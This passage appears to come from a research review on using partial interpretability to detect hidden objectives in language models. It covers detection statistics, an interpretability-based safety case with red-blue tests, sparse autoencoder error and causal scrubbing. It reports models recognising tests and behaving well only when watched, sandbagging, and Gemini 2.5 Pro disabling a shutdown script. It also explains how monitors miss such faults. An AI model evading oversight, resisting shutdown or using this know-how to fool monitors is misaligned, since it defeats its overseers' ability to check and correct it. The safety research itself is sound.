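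This helps the case for partial explanations, because a search can be useful even when the share explained is low. It also means that advocates have to measure detection power directly, using models with planted behaviours, because nobody knows which models have real hidden objectives. Marks and colleagues, for example, gave a model a hidden goal and had other researchers, who did not know the goal, try to find it.

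The results are only estimates. If examiners found the fault in all of 20 planted-behaviour models, they could be 95% confident that their power was above 86%, but not above 90%. To show a power of 99.91% with the same confidence, they would need about 3,500 planted-behaviour models and no misses. The planted faults would also have to resemble real ones, and testing more models cannot guarantee that.

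### Why several clean results may add little

The obvious way round this is to run several imperfect searches. If three independent examinations each have 60% power and a 5% false-alarm rate, and all of them find nothing, the probability of a hidden objective falls from 10% to 0.8%. Nine such examinations would bring it below one in ten thousand. (They would also raise at least one false alarm on 37% of harmless models.)

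But examinations of the same model are rarely independent. Suppose all three use the same sparse autoencoder, and 30% of hidden objectives leave no trace in its dictionary. Each examination finds a trace six times out of seven when there is one, so its power is still 60%. Three clean results now lower the probability only to 3.8%, because most of the objectives that the first examination misses are ones the others can't find either. Even examiners who never overlooked a trace or raised a false alarm could not get the probability below 3.2% with this dictionary.

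Kaur describes a similar limit for behavioural tests. If a model follows a single policy of behaving well whenever it infers that it is being tested, every test it recognises shows only the behaviour that policy produces. The data processing inequality, a mathematical result, then limits the total information from these tests to what can pass through the policy, however many are run.

A search of the model's internals depends less on the model's policy than behavioural testing does, because examiners can look at how the model arrives at its good behaviour as well as the behaviour itself. This is the main reason to expect internal evidence to add something that more behavioural testing would not. It does not guarantee that the two kinds of evidence are independent. A model that misbehaves only when it believes nobody is watching may have no harmful plan in its activations during a test, and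 an examiner who studies its internals only on test transcripts would then miss the problem too.

### A safety case built on detection

Roger Grosse sketched a hypothetical safety case for Anthropic that is based on interpretability, and it is an unusually detailed attempt to turn a partial explanation into an argument about detection. The developer can't rule out that its model is able to sabotage the company's work (for example, by writing subtle security flaws into software), conceal its abilities until release, or undermine the procedures in which the company uses it to check other models. So the developer argues that the model could not do these things without being caught.

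Preparation starts with a list of sabotage-related concepts, such as deception, secret agendas and malign plans. A weaker model, which has raised no concern in sabotage tests, labels every feature in the dictionaries, and the developer selects those related to the list. Researchers add the features that respond to provoked misbehaviour and sort all the candidates by hand. Features of moderate concern, such as deception, can be active in harmless conversations, so the system only points them out to the user and logs the conversation if the user has agreed. The system ends the session only for features of high concern.

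Because the developer withdraws the model after more than a few of these alarms, the sketch needs a far lower false-alarm rate than the 5% in the example above. In a service with ten million sessions a day, a rate of one per million sessions would produce ten false alarms a day.

The developer also tries to stop the model from recognising tests. It looks for features that track whether the model treats a statement as true. It then runs each test twice, first telling the model that this is an unmonitored conversation with a real person, and then that this is a test before release. Each time, it adjusts the truth features so that the model acts as if it believed the statement. A model that deliberately underperforms in tests should do better when told it is unmonitored. In the sketch, the model does no better, and it never takes any of the planted opportunities to misbehave.

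Throughout, the developer avoids using the monitored features in training, so that training does not encourage the model to suppress them. This restriction could be a significant drawback if training on the features turned out to be useful, and Anthropic suggests that a weaker version might be enough.

The developer can run its check on the three planted-behaviour models in one of two ways. The easier way is to learn the features once, from the model before its final stages of training, and test whether they still detect misbehaviour in versions derived from it. This works only if features keep their meaning through the later training. The more laborious way is to repeat the whole procedure on each planted-behaviour model, without using any information about how it was trained. This comes close to measuring detection power directly, because it includes the steps at which people choose and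 recognise features. By the calculation used above, the sketch's three successes out of three show with 95% confidence only that the power is above 37%. At 37%, a clean result would lower a 10% probability to 6.9%.

The sample-size argument is meant to ensure that the dictionaries don't miss a backdoor's features, but its condition, f × B ≥ R, guarantees enough examples only on average. In the earlier case, the backdoor has 1,000 examples and the autoencoder needs to see 100 of them. A random tenth of the data contains fewer than 100 of the backdoor's examples about half the time. For a 99.9% chance of including at least 100, a developer would have to use about 13.5% of the data.

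The last check is a red-blue test, in which a red team builds a misaligned model and a blue team tries to catch it. The red team knows the blue team's procedure but not the specific features it monitors. It may build the model however it likes, as long as it can plausibly explain how the fault could arise in training. For instance, if it edits the weights so that the model responds strangely to one exact sequence of words, it has to explain how that could happen, perhaps through tampering with the training data. In the sketch, the blue team catches every model. Catching models built to avoid detection is better evidence than catching the same number of models with faults that nobody tried to hide.

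Anthropic says that the safety case ultimately rests on this test, and doubts that anyone could easily say what would count as passing it. If the red team won one round and the blue team then improved its methods and won every later round, the improved methods might still work only on the few faults that people know how to plant. The referees' interpretation of the plausibility rule could also decide the result. Monitoring could fail if the model's internal representations changed during a long task until the features no longer detected strategic reasoning. Labelling the most subtle features might also require a model so capable that the developer couldn't trust it either.

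### A test that internal evidence corrected

The Claude Sonnet experiment that Nanda cited in his talk resembles the one with the truth features, but Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic ran it on a real model, in 2025. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025) recounts that when Anthropic ran its usual alignment tests on Claude Sonnet 4.5 before release, the measured rate of misaligned behaviour unexpectedly dropped to 0%. The model had become much better at recognising the tests, and it chose the most ethical action to pass them. Lindsey's team found a direction in the model's activations associated with this recognition and subtracted it while the model was running, a technique known as steering. The measured rate rose to roughly 8%.

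For this, the researchers needed only one direction that affected whether the model treated a situation as a test. Without it, they would have recorded the test result as clean, and more tests of the same kind would also have produced zero.

The experiment shows that the 0% was unreliable, which the behavioural result alone did not reveal. The 8% does not estimate how often the model would misbehave in use. Steering only partly removed the model's awareness of being tested, so the true rate on these tests could be higher. But Grosse warns in the sketch that steering can push a model into a highly unusual state in which it behaves differently from normal, so some of the 8% may come from the intervention.

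### The portfolio argument

Nanda generalises from cases like this one. In his interview with Wiblin, he said his expectations for interpretability had moved from a low chance of an incredibly big deal to a high chance of a medium one. He favours what safety engineers call the Swiss cheese model, in which every safeguard has holes but several layers together stop most accidents as long as the holes don't line up. The introduction to the interview suggests that detecting 90% of the concepts a model is using, 90% of the time, should be a real help if other techniques fill the gaps.

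*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* attributes the field's useful results so far to "highly-incomplete but useful understanding of models". It also explains why Nanda's team at Google DeepMind cut back its work on sparse autoencoders. The team had spent much of 2024 improving reconstruction scores, but did not know how small the error had to be or what it implied about the tool's abilities. The team learned more from proxy tasks, which are concrete tests that stand in for a real safety goal, such as finding a hidden goal planted in a model. On those tasks, it found sparse autoencoders useful for discovering things nobody was looking for, but usually not the best choice when researchers already knew what they wanted to find.

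Proxy tasks can mislead too. Nanda's example is a lie detector that reacts only when a model openly reasons that it should lie. Its detection power would be close to 100% on a benchmark made of such cases but close to zero against a model that deceived strategically, which is the case that matters.

His team also recommends trying simple methods before complicated ones, including methods that don't look inside the model at all. When Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script meant to shut it down, the team first read the model's written reasoning. The model seemed confused about whether to finish its task or allow the shutdown. The team changed the prompt to say that the shutdown took priority, and the model then always complied. They never had to examine its activations, so a portfolio can include interpretability without using it every time.

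One commenter on the post complained that whole areas of AI safety no longer aim to solve misalignment and settle for small reductions in risk. Others replied that most progress happens through small improvements. The two sides disagree about where researchers should spend their time, but either could accept that partial evidence raises confidence.

*The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, a 2026 critique, raises a problem that matters more for assurance. Interpretability takes a lot of work, and its results have to compete with easier methods that look only at a model's outputs. The work that survives is whatever beats those methods on a metric, whether or not it produced any understanding. This could damage a portfolio. Suppose behavioural tests catch 70 of 100 faulty models. Tool A catches 60, but the behavioural tests also catch 57 of those. Tool B catches only 30, but the behavioural tests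 miss 21 of those. Adding Tool A reduces the number of undetected faulty models from 30 to 27, while adding Tool B reduces it to 9. Researchers who ranked the tools by overall score would choose Tool A, even though Tool B adds more to the portfolio. A tool's contribution depends on how well it detects the faults that every other method misses, and those faults are the hardest to collect for a test.

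### The open-box fallacy

In *The Open-Box Fallacy*, Konrad, Adam and colleagues (2026) go further than Nanda and argue that an explanation should never be the deciding condition for using an AI system. They accept what they call the open-box principle, that knowledge of a system's mechanisms is relevant to whether people should use it, but consider it a fallacy to treat that knowledge as decisive. In their view, it isn't necessary when people can check the system's outputs independently, and it isn't sufficient when nobody monitors the system or answers for its mistakes.

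Konrad and colleagues compare AI systems with surgeons. Nobody requires a theory of a surgeon's brain before letting her operate. Hospitals and regulators rely on examinations, supervised practice, records of outcomes, liability for malpractice and the power to withdraw her licence. Konrad and colleagues want a similar arrangement for AI, in which institutions authorise a system for one particular use on the basis of mechanistic evidence, behavioural evaluation, independent review, and input from experts and affected people. They list six conditions, including monitoring after release, a way for people to appeal, and a procedure for withdrawing the system. If any condition is missing, strength in the others can't make up for it.

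The paper cites a study by Basu and colleagues of a medical application, which found a gap of 53 percentage points between how well researchers could detect hazards in a model's internal representations and how well its outputs reflected them. Konrad and colleagues take this as a sign that understanding a model doesn't necessarily let people control it. That is a fair objection to expecting an explanation to fix a model, but the result is encouraging for assurance because the model's internal representations contained information about danger that its outputs did not show.

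The surgeon comparison is weakest where safety researchers are most worried. Outcome records are useful for surgeons partly because a surgeon can't easily behave one way under observation and another way elsewhere for years. The paper reports that Gemini 2.5 Pro could distinguish evaluations from real use nearly as well as people could. It also accepts that looking inside a model is plausibly the most direct way to detect a deceptive objective, and that mechanistic evidence is necessary wherever it is the only reliable signal. This is a large concession, because a claim that an advanced model has no hidden objective may be such a case. If it is, the authorities would depend on mechanistic evidence, however incomplete. The concession is still consistent with the paper's position that such evidence is not enough to authorise a system.

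### The danger of false confidence

The arithmetic in favour of partial explanations depends on people knowing how powerful their search was and concluding no more than it supports. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in their survey *Understanding AI from the Inside*, doubt that people will. They call false confidence perhaps the "most insidious risk" of mechanistic interpretability. In one of their examples, a safety team gives a model additional safety training and then inspects the 1,000 sparse autoencoder features that seem most relevant to malicious behaviour. It finds none that contributes to deception and concludes that the model is safer. But the team did not inspect features with harmless-looking descriptions, which can also influence deceptive behaviour.

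Examining only 1,000 features can be reasonable, since a well-chosen sample can have far more detection power than its size suggests. But the team chose features by their descriptions, so the search is least likely to detect mechanisms whose descriptions are misleading. The safety training may have made this worse by suppressing features that look suspicious and leaving others that have the same function. To conclude that the training helped, the team would at least need to know that the same search found something before the training.

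A team that overestimates its detection power can be far too confident in a clean result. If it believes its power is 95%, a clean result lowers a 10% probability of a hidden objective to about 0.6%. If its power is really 30%, the probability after a clean result is 7.6%, thirteen times as high.

Researchers have already drawn conclusions of this kind too quickly. Nanda told Wiblin about a well-known method for editing a model's factual knowledge. Its inventors used it to make a model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome. When asked how to reach the tower, the model gave directions to Rome, which suggested that the edit had replaced the old fact. Later work indicated that the edit had instead added a new, very strong association that suppressed the old one. After a mention of the Eiffel Tower, an edited model could say that Barack Obama was born in Rome. Mistaking suppression for deletion would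 be serious if the fact were a recipe for a weapon, because recovering suppressed knowledge is much easier than recreating deleted knowledge. Barez and colleagues give another example, from networks trained on a type of algebraic problem. One team explained the algorithm in 2023, a second argued in 2024 that this explanation was incomplete and offered another, and a third showed in 2025 that both were incomplete.

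The survey recommends that researchers state what they examined, for example by writing "no deception circuit was found within nodes and edges with top-10% attribution scores" instead of claiming that no such circuit exists. It also recommends combining the analysis with behavioural tests and adversarial evaluation. This is good practice, and it would have prevented the overstatement in the example of the 1,000 features. But readers can't calculate how much to change their minds from the coverage of a search alone. In another of the survey's examples, an analysis covers 30% of a model's computations and finds no deception. Its detection power could be close to zero or close to 100%, depending on how the researchers chose the 30%. The researchers would also have to report their results on planted-behaviour models, including how many they tried, what kinds of fault those models had, and in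 how many they missed the fault.

Defenders of partial explanations can fairly reply that the objection applies to every kind of safety evidence. A developer can also read too much into a clean benchmark result, and nobody proposes to stop running benchmarks for that reason. Barez and colleagues think that partial understanding combined with robust behavioural safeguards may already be enough for general AI services, though not for high-stakes uses.

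Even a correctly calculated result can do harm if it leads a developer to drop another safeguard. Suppose a developer has a monitoring system that would prevent 60% of the harm from a hidden objective. With a 10% probability of such an objective, the remaining risk is 4%. The developer then pays for an examination of the model's internals with 60% power, gets a clean result, correctly lowers the probability to 4.5%, and switches the monitoring off to save money. The risk is now 4.5%, higher than before the examination. With the monitoring still on, it would have fallen to 1.8%.

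## How much current explanations miss, and whether it is noise

It matters how much an explanation leaves out and what that remainder contains, because any working mechanism in it could be the one that a safety claim rules out. If the remainder were pure noise, even people who demand near-complete explanations would have little reason to worry about it.

A remainder is unstructured if the shortest way to describe it is to list its values, as with rounding errors. It is structured if it follows a pattern that the explanation has not captured. A structured remainder does not necessarily reflect a mechanism, because the pattern may come from the measuring tool, as when a thermometer always reads two degrees low.

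### How much performance an explanation recovers

Chan, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues, in *Rigorously Testing Interpretability Hypotheses Using Causal Scrubbing*, proposed a way to measure how much of a network's behaviour an explanation accounts for. The explanation has to state what information each part of the network uses. The experimenters then replace internal values with values from other inputs that the explanation treats as equivalent. If the explanation is right, the network should work as well as before. The score is

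share recovered = (L_scrambled − L_explained) / (L_scrambled − L_intact)

L is the loss, which grows as the network gives less probability to the right answer. L_intact is the loss of the normal network, L_scrambled is its loss when the experimenters shuffle values without regard to any explanation, and L_explained is its loss when they shuffle only what the explanation allows.

Simple explanations tend to do poorly on tests like this. One of the best-known mechanisms in language models is the induction head, an attention head that continues a repeated sequence. If "Ada Lovelace" has appeared once and the text reaches "Ada" again, the head raises the score of "Lovelace". In the written debate *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?*, Greenblatt, Nanda and colleagues (2023) estimated that a few lines of Python that followed this rule exactly, used in place of such a head, would recover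 10–20% of the performance lost when the head's output is overwritten with its average. Earlier causal scrubbing results informed the estimate, and one participant warned that such figures might depend heavily on which model is studied.

At least some of what the rule misses is mechanism rather than noise. *Causal Scrubbing, 2022*, a set of reading notes on the method, reports that a first hypothesis about induction in a two-layer network recovered 35% of its performance. The researchers then revised the hypothesis, for example by letting the attention head compare three consecutive tokens (words or pieces of words) instead of one, which raised the figure to 86%. If these second-hand notes are accurate, 51 of the 65 missing points came from rules missing from the first hypothesis.

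The debate's best example of a well-explained component was an attention head in GPT-2 small that Callum McDougall, Arthur Conmy and Cody Rushing had studied. When earlier layers are about to repeat a word that has already appeared in the text, this head lowers the word's score, which the researchers called copy suppression. On general text, restricting the head to this kind of behaviour kept 77% of its contribution. Restricting it to a more specific version of the explanation, which also stated what information the head uses to choose where to attend, kept only 30–40%. The second result is closer to a test of how the head works, while the first measures how well the explanation captures roughly what it does.

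In a 2025 forum comment, a participant in the debate wrote more broadly that, as far as they knew, no explanation had accounted for more than about 20–50% of even the tiny part of a model it was meant to explain. This estimate was based on the causal scrubbing results and the debate itself, so it summarises the figures above rather than adding a new measurement. The looser copy-suppression score of 77% is above that range. The estimate is best read as an informed sceptic's impression of work on language models up to about 2023.

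### Why a high score can still mean little

The percentage of loss recovered depends heavily on what counts as zero. The team that developed causal scrubbing also tested a small network that judges whether a sequence of brackets is balanced. Their final explanation recovered 72% of the loss, which left the network with a loss of 1.22. Always guessing a 26% chance of "balanced", the share of balanced sequences in the data, would have given a loss of 0.573, so the network running on the explanation did worse than a constant guess. The 72% was high because the scrambled network used as the zero point was confidently wrong, which the loss penalizes severely. The researchers still considered the explanation meaningful, because they expected that a simple adjustment for overconfidence would make the network much better than the constant guess.

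Language models have the opposite problem. Most of their improvement over an ablated model comes from basic grammar and common words, so the easy part of the task takes up most of the scale. *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?* points out that GPT-2 small, a very weak model by current standards, is already most of the way to GPT-4 on this scale. An explanation of GPT-4 that covered only what GPT-2 small can do would therefore score well and omit everything that makes GPT-4 more capable. By one participant's rough calculation, an explanation that recovered less than 98% of GPT-4's performance, relative to a baseline that uses only word or word-pair frequencies, would reduce GPT-4 to the level of GPT-3.5.

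Another participant replied that much of the safety-relevant difference between the two models comes from a few crucial places where GPT-4 is right and GPT-3.5 is wrong. This is plausible, and it makes the percentage even less useful, because an explanation that recovers 99% of performance could miss all of those places while one that recovers 90% includes them.

### A wrong explanation or a clumsy experiment

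If a network performs worse after an ablation, the undescribed parts may do something important, or the experiment may have damaged the network. Participants in the debate disagreed about which was more likely.

Ablation can cause damage in several ways. Transformers repeatedly rescale their activations by overall size, so overwriting one head can change how strongly later layers respond to everything else. Overwriting it with values from another input may also bring in information that makes no sense in context. And if an explanation includes one head but omits another that partly cancels it, scrambling the omitted head leaves the included one far too strong. The missing performance would then come from a simple correction the network normally makes, and there might be no further algorithm to find.

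A sceptic in the debate saw no reason to assume that the ablation caused the loss, since an importantly wrong explanation could equally have caused it. One proposed test was to keep the explained part, retrain the rest of the network around it, and see how much performance returns. Retraining could undo the kinds of damage described above, but it could also let the network rebuild the mechanism the explanation had missed. The experimenters would then blame a clumsy ablation for a real gap in the explanation.

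Experiments can also underestimate how much an explanation misses. A wrong hypothesis may make the scrambled network worse on some inputs and better on others. If these effects cancel, the average loss matches the intact network's and the explanation scores 100%. Later work on causal scrubbing found examples of this. So the score does not set a reliable upper or lower limit on how much mechanism is missing.

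A score of 100% is not always the right goal. Some of a network's behaviour may be noise, and an explanation that reproduced all of the behaviour would have to account for the noise too. Even a network with random weights produces outputs, and explaining exactly why it gives one meaningless answer rather than another would take a great deal of work.

The participants had some direct evidence of what an explanation leaves out. Researchers took the 5% of cases where the copy-suppression head helped most and used a program to remove those that fit the explanation. As one participant remembered it, most of a random sample of the rest were variants of copy suppression that the program had failed to recognise. In one kind, the model had split a word into pieces because no space came before it. This remainder was structured and harmless. But the researchers had chosen cases where the head improved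 the prediction of ordinary text, which a harmful behaviour would not necessarily do.

French-detecting neurons provide weaker evidence of the same sort. Researchers have found several neurons that activate on French text. Some affect the model far more than others, and they probably don't all do the same job. One participant expected that if such a neuron's value were predicted from whether the text is French, the prediction error would "contain a lot of signal". Larger sparse autoencoders also tend to split one general feature into several specific ones, which suggests that general labels hide finer distinctions.

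### What sparse autoencoders leave behind

Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024) studied the part of activations that sparse autoencoders fail to reconstruct in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*. Earlier work had shown that larger dictionaries reconstruct activations better, but that the error seems to level off above zero. One suggestion was that this remaining error is something like random noise, which a sparse dictionary cannot represent.

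The researchers used published sparse autoencoders for three open models, Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B, and collected about 247,000 activations from ordinary text. For each activation x, the error is the difference between x and its reconstruction x̂. They looked for a fixed matrix B such that

x − x̂ ≈ B x

so that multiplying the original activation by B predicts the error. They fitted B on 150,000 activations and tested it on the other 97,000.

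If the errors were unrelated to the activations, B would predict nothing. It predicted between 15% and 72% of the variance in the error vector, depending on the model, layer and dictionary, and about half in a typical case. A similar prediction of the error's size alone explained 70–95% of the variance. The token the model was reading, the size of the activation, and how badly the model was predicting the text were usually much poorer predictors of the error's size. Sparse autoencoders also tend to make their reconstructions slightly too small, by about 10% for the Gemma dictionaries. If this explained the result, the predicted error would have pointed in almost the same direction as x, and it did not.

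The remainder therefore has structure, but this doesn't imply that it contains hidden mechanisms. In the earlier example, the dictionary captures only the larger of an activation's two parts, so the error is the smaller part. If the two parts lie along different directions, a matrix can recover the smaller one exactly. B then predicts 100% of the error, both when the smaller part is random noise and when it determines whether the model refuses a request. Linear predictability shows that the dictionary systematically misses certain directions, but not what the network uses them for.

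The part of the error that cannot be predicted linearly from the model's activations, which Engels and colleagues call nonlinear error, is not necessarily noise. Some of it could arise because many sparse autoencoders ignore a feature until its strength passes a threshold. If the threshold is 1, a feature with strength 0.9 produces an error of 0.9 and a feature with strength 1.1 produces none. A linear function cannot reproduce that jump. The feature is already in the dictionary, so this error does not hide a new mechanism, but someone monitoring the feature would miss its weaker appearances.

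To test whether mistakes in choosing features explain the nonlinear error, Engels and colleagues kept the dictionary and used a more careful method to choose which features to activate and how strongly. The total unexplained variance fell by 3–5%, but the nonlinear error hardly changed, so these mistakes explain little of it.

### Testing the two parts of the error

Engels and colleagues then asked whether the error contains features that a better dictionary would learn. They took an autoencoder with about 16,000 features, whose error was roughly half linear and half nonlinear, and trained a new autoencoder on each half. The new autoencoders left about 54% of the variance unexplained for the linear half and about 59% for the nonlinear half. Features learned from the linear half also scored about five percentage points higher on an automated interpretability test.

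Suppose the original dictionary explained 80% of the variance in the activations, leaving 10 points of linear error and 10 of nonlinear error. The two new dictionaries would recover about 4.6 and 4.1 of these points. A second round of the same method would therefore explain nearly half of what the first round missed, but about 11 points, still a large share of the variance, would remain unexplained.

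Engels and colleagues interpret the difference between the linear and nonlinear parts of the error as evidence that the nonlinear part contains fewer unlearned features. Another test supports this. If a vector is a sum of nearly perpendicular features, each with a typical strength when active, then its squared length is roughly a sum of fixed contributions from the active features, and a linear function of the activation should predict it well. The prediction was almost perfect for the original activations, but notably worse for the nonlinear error than for the linear error.

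Larger dictionaries reduce the linear error. In the middle layers, though, the nonlinear error stayed about the same as dictionaries grew, as long as they used the same number of features at a time. If this trend continues, making dictionaries of this type larger will eventually bring almost no further improvement, and a constant nonlinear error will remain. The trend was less clear in other layers, where the nonlinear error shrank somewhat.

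A small autoencoder and a larger one mostly reconstructed the same tokens badly. A mechanism that operates mainly on those tokens would remain poorly described at every size, so developers cannot rely on scaling to uncover everything.

None of this shows whether the model uses the error, so the researchers ran Gemma 2 9B with the reconstruction in place of the real activations, which made its predictions worse, and then added back the two parts of the error one at a time. Each part restored performance roughly in proportion to its size. A part that had no effect on later layers would have restored nothing, so both parts evidently affect them.

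Engels and colleagues also describe a dispute about how strongly later layers respond to reconstruction error. Wes Gurnee found that replacing activations with their reconstructions did more damage than random changes of the same size. Other researchers later found no such gap when they compared against changes in the direction from one real activation to another. So the network responds to reconstruction error about as strongly as to an ordinary difference between two inputs, and much more strongly than to random noise.

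That is good evidence that the remainder is not irrelevant noise, but much weaker evidence about rare dangerous mechanisms. A mechanism that operates on one token in a million has about a 22% chance of appearing at least once among 247,000 activations.

The unexplained part also affects circuit analysis, in which researchers trace how features in one layer influence features in the next. Engels and colleagues say that such analysis relies on large noise terms that make the circuits harder to interpret. They could predict up to about 10% of the total error at one layer from the reconstructed outputs of the components just before it, so this method could fill only a small part of the gap in a circuit.

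### Patterns in networks that have learned nothing

A sparse autoencoder with thousands of directions to choose from can partly reconstruct any data, including pure noise. Recovering 41% of the nonlinear error is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how much the same method would recover from data with no underlying mechanism.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that this comparison should be routine. Its title refers to a 2009 study in which neuroscientists scanned a dead salmon's brain while showing it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found brain regions that appeared to respond to the people's emotions. The researchers had tested many regions without correcting for the number of tests, so some passed by chance.

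The paper's AI equivalent passes 300 sentences from film reviews through BERT, an older language model, with all its weights set at random. This network has learned nothing, but some of its internal values still correlate with whether a review is positive at the usual 5% significance threshold. About 30 of 600 such tests would be expected to pass by chance, and the standard correction for multiple tests would remove most of them. A simple classifier trained on the network's activations also predicts sentiment better than chance, which is a harder problem because that result is not a statistical accident. A random network can preserve a good deal of information about which words went in, and a word like "awful" indicates sentiment whether or not the network has learned what it means.

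The proposed remedy is to repeat the whole analysis on a randomised copy of the network and count only what it finds in the trained network beyond what it finds in the copy. For classifiers of this kind, the comparison eliminates some false discoveries and makes others much smaller. Researchers can also randomise a single block of layers, rotate the activations at random, or use a copy from partway through training, depending on which alternative explanation they want to rule out.

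Sparse autoencoders do not always pass such a comparison. The paper cites a 2025 study by Heap and colleagues that found apparently interpretable features in transformers with random weights. Sam Marks had earlier reported a more reassuring result in the comments on the debate between Greenblatt and colleagues. He and two collaborators trained autoencoders on the small model Pythia-70m and on a randomised version of it. Most features from the randomised model looked meaningless and were active on more than a tenth of all tokens, and the best responded to a single word. When the team kept the original table that turns words into numbers and randomised everything else, the best features responded to groups such as "make", "makes" and "making".

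Adam Jermyn added that he and his colleagues had also found features from a randomised model much less interpretable. Ryan Greenblatt pointed out that the automated scores in that work were similar with and without randomisation, possibly because single-word features are easy for an automated method to describe. So the result may depend on whether people or programs judge the features.

This weakens part of the evidence about the remainder. The five-point advantage for features from the linear error came from an automated test that compared the two halves of the error with each other, which does not show how either would compare with the error from a randomised network. The evidence from adding the error back is stronger, because it measures what the network does with the error and does not depend on anyone finding the features meaningful.

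Randomised comparisons can show that a pattern a researcher found is an artefact, but they can't reveal a mechanism that the researcher's method missed. A developer could pass every such test for the described part of a model and still know very little about the rest.

### Backup mechanisms and competing explanations

An explanation that scores 100% can still leave out a working mechanism. Suppose a model contains two mechanisms, A and B, and either is enough to make it call a payment tool without permission. Researchers describe A, scramble everything else, and find that the behaviour is unchanged. Their explanation therefore scores 100%, and B appears to contribute nothing. If the developer then removes A, the model will still make unauthorised payments through B.

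This can happen in real networks. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* cites work on the hydra effect, in which ablating one part of a language model changes little because other parts compensate. It calls the general problem overdetermination, meaning that several mechanisms are each sufficient for the same behaviour. To find B, researchers would have to remove A and see whether the behaviour survives, because keeping A and scrambling the rest would not reveal B. Testing every combination soon becomes impractical, because even 20 components have more than a million possible subsets.

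Redundancy is one reason why several incompatible explanations can fit the same behaviour equally well. The paper reports that exhaustive searches of very small networks have found many such explanations, even in random networks. Minor experimental choices can change which explanation a researcher reaches, so the remainder depends partly on the chosen explanation. A researcher could describe A and leave B in the remainder, or the reverse, and get the same score.

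Several explanations can fit a network equally well but predict different behaviour elsewhere. The paper distinguishes this from the more familiar problem in which even the best available explanation fits poorly. Researchers with a poor fit can see that something is missing, but those with a good fit may not realise that such alternatives exist. The paper recommends that researchers declare which questions their explanation is meant to answer, report how far it still differs from the network and how uncertain that figure is, and test it against randomised alternatives. For a safety case, the choice of questions probably matters most, because an explanation that answers questions about normal use may have no bearing on an attack.

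### When the inputs change

An explanation can leave almost nothing unexplained on the data used to build it and a lot unexplained on other data. In the comments on the 2023 debate, Lucius Bushnaq illustrated this with an imaginary network that draws animals. Its first layers turn a request into fifty numbers for traits such as furriness, size and tail length, and its later layers use these numbers to draw. A sparse autoencoder trained on the later layers might learn features for "giraffe" and "elephant", because those patterns recur in the data.

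A dictionary with a feature for every animal in the data could reconstruct the activations almost perfectly. But the network draws animals from fifty numbers, not from a list of animals, and suitable values would make it draw a unicorn even if none had appeared in training. Neither the dictionary nor its reconstruction score would reveal this ability.

The commenter nostalgebraist thought the example fitted language models poorly because a language model performs a huge number of different tasks, usually about one at a time, and a dictionary of limited size has no room for a separate feature for every combination within every task. The dictionary might therefore learn something like the fifty general numbers instead. This is a reasonable argument that the problem is smaller in language models, but it depends on the size of the dictionary, and developers who want to explain more of a model's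 activity tend to use larger ones.

Experiments also suggest that explanations may not hold on new inputs. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* reports that circuits often fail to generalise, citing a 2025 study, and says the same of sparse autoencoders. This matters more for safety than leaving a moderate amount unexplained on ordinary text, because the most important inputs may be ones that nobody used when building the explanation.

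A 2026 project from the Anthropic Fellows Program tested a range of current tools on unexpected behaviour by language models. Its pipeline, CHIVE, looks for such behaviour and investigates each case by editing the prompt and measuring how the responses change. The researchers then asked AI agents to predict the results of these experiments. Agents with tools for reading the model's activations did no better than agents that only read the transcript.

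The tools may have found real information that was already in the transcript, which would make them redundant rather than wrong. But when an edit changed the model's behaviour, something inside the model responded to the edit, and the tools did not help the agents predict the change. In those cases, the tools left out or failed to convey part of the mechanism behind the change.

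## Whether the unexplained part can be bounded by proof

Researchers who cannot describe the remainder may still be able to bound its effect with worst-case ablation. They calculate what the described parts do, assume that the undescribed parts take whatever values would harm performance most, and check whether the network still gives the right answer. If it does, it would also give the right answer with any other values in those parts. An ordinary ablation sets the undescribed parts to zero or to an average, which tests only one of the many things those parts might do.

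Gross and colleagues developed the method, which they call pessimal ablation, on their 151 networks that output the largest of four numbers. They wanted to prove statements of the form

average score ≥ b

where the average runs over a stated distribution of inputs. Their score is accuracy on uniformly random lists, but it could be any measure that someone can define formally. Each proof has two parts. One is a program that reads a network's weights and calculates b. The other is a mathematical argument that b never exceeds the true average, whatever the weights are.

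The argument covers every possible set of weights, so nobody has to trust the explanation, which only helps the researchers write a program that gives a useful answer. A wrong explanation makes b low but cannot make it too high. The scores in the previous section lack this guarantee, since a poor choice of baseline can make a wrong explanation look good.

The list 5, 41, 12, 40 illustrates the calculation, using figures from the network that Gross and colleagues studied most closely. Attending to the largest number usually gives the correct answer a lead of at least 7 points over every other answer. Attending to a smaller number can favour a wrong answer by about 43 points. The head gives 40 about 1/3.4 of the weight it gives 41, so someone who doesn't track which answer the 40 favours has to allow for a shift of 43/3.4, or about 13 points. Because that could overturn a lead of 7, they can't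 certify the list and have to count it as an error, even though the network probably answers it correctly. If the list contained 38 instead of 40, the head would give it about 1/39 of the weight it gives 41. The possible shift would be only 1.1 points, so they could certify the list. The bound b is the share of all lists they can certify.

### What shorter proofs cost

Running the network on all 16.8 million lists proves its exact accuracy. This takes about 141 trillion arithmetic operations and doesn't require understanding how the network works. Gross and colleagues compared this brute-force proof with 101 shorter ones.

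The cubic proof treats the attention, copying and direct paths separately. The head's output is a weighted mixture, and a mixture of several numbers can do no more harm than the worst of them alone. To certify 5, 41, 12, 40, we therefore only need to check lists that contain 41, end in 40 and include at most one other number, either 5 or 12. The proof is called cubic because the number of cases grows with the cube of the number of possible values, here 64. It also assumes the least favorable order of the numbers.

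The sub-cubic proofs avoid checking every combination of three numbers. They rely on the head giving more weight to larger numbers, and they assume the worst case for all numbers far enough below the largest, as in the example with 38.

| Proof | Operations | Proven accuracy | Unexplained dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brute force | 2^47 | 0.9992 | 2^30 |
| Cubic | 2^25 | 0.9531 | 2^14 |
| Sub-cubic | 2^21 | 0.702 | 2^13 |
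| Sub-cubic, without the averaging trick described below | 2^21 | 0.349 | 2^13 |
| Sub-cubic, with the attention path reduced to its main pattern | 2^22 | 0.675 | 2^12 |
| Sub-cubic, with the cheapest bounds on the attention and direct paths | 2^21 | 0.283 | 2^13 |

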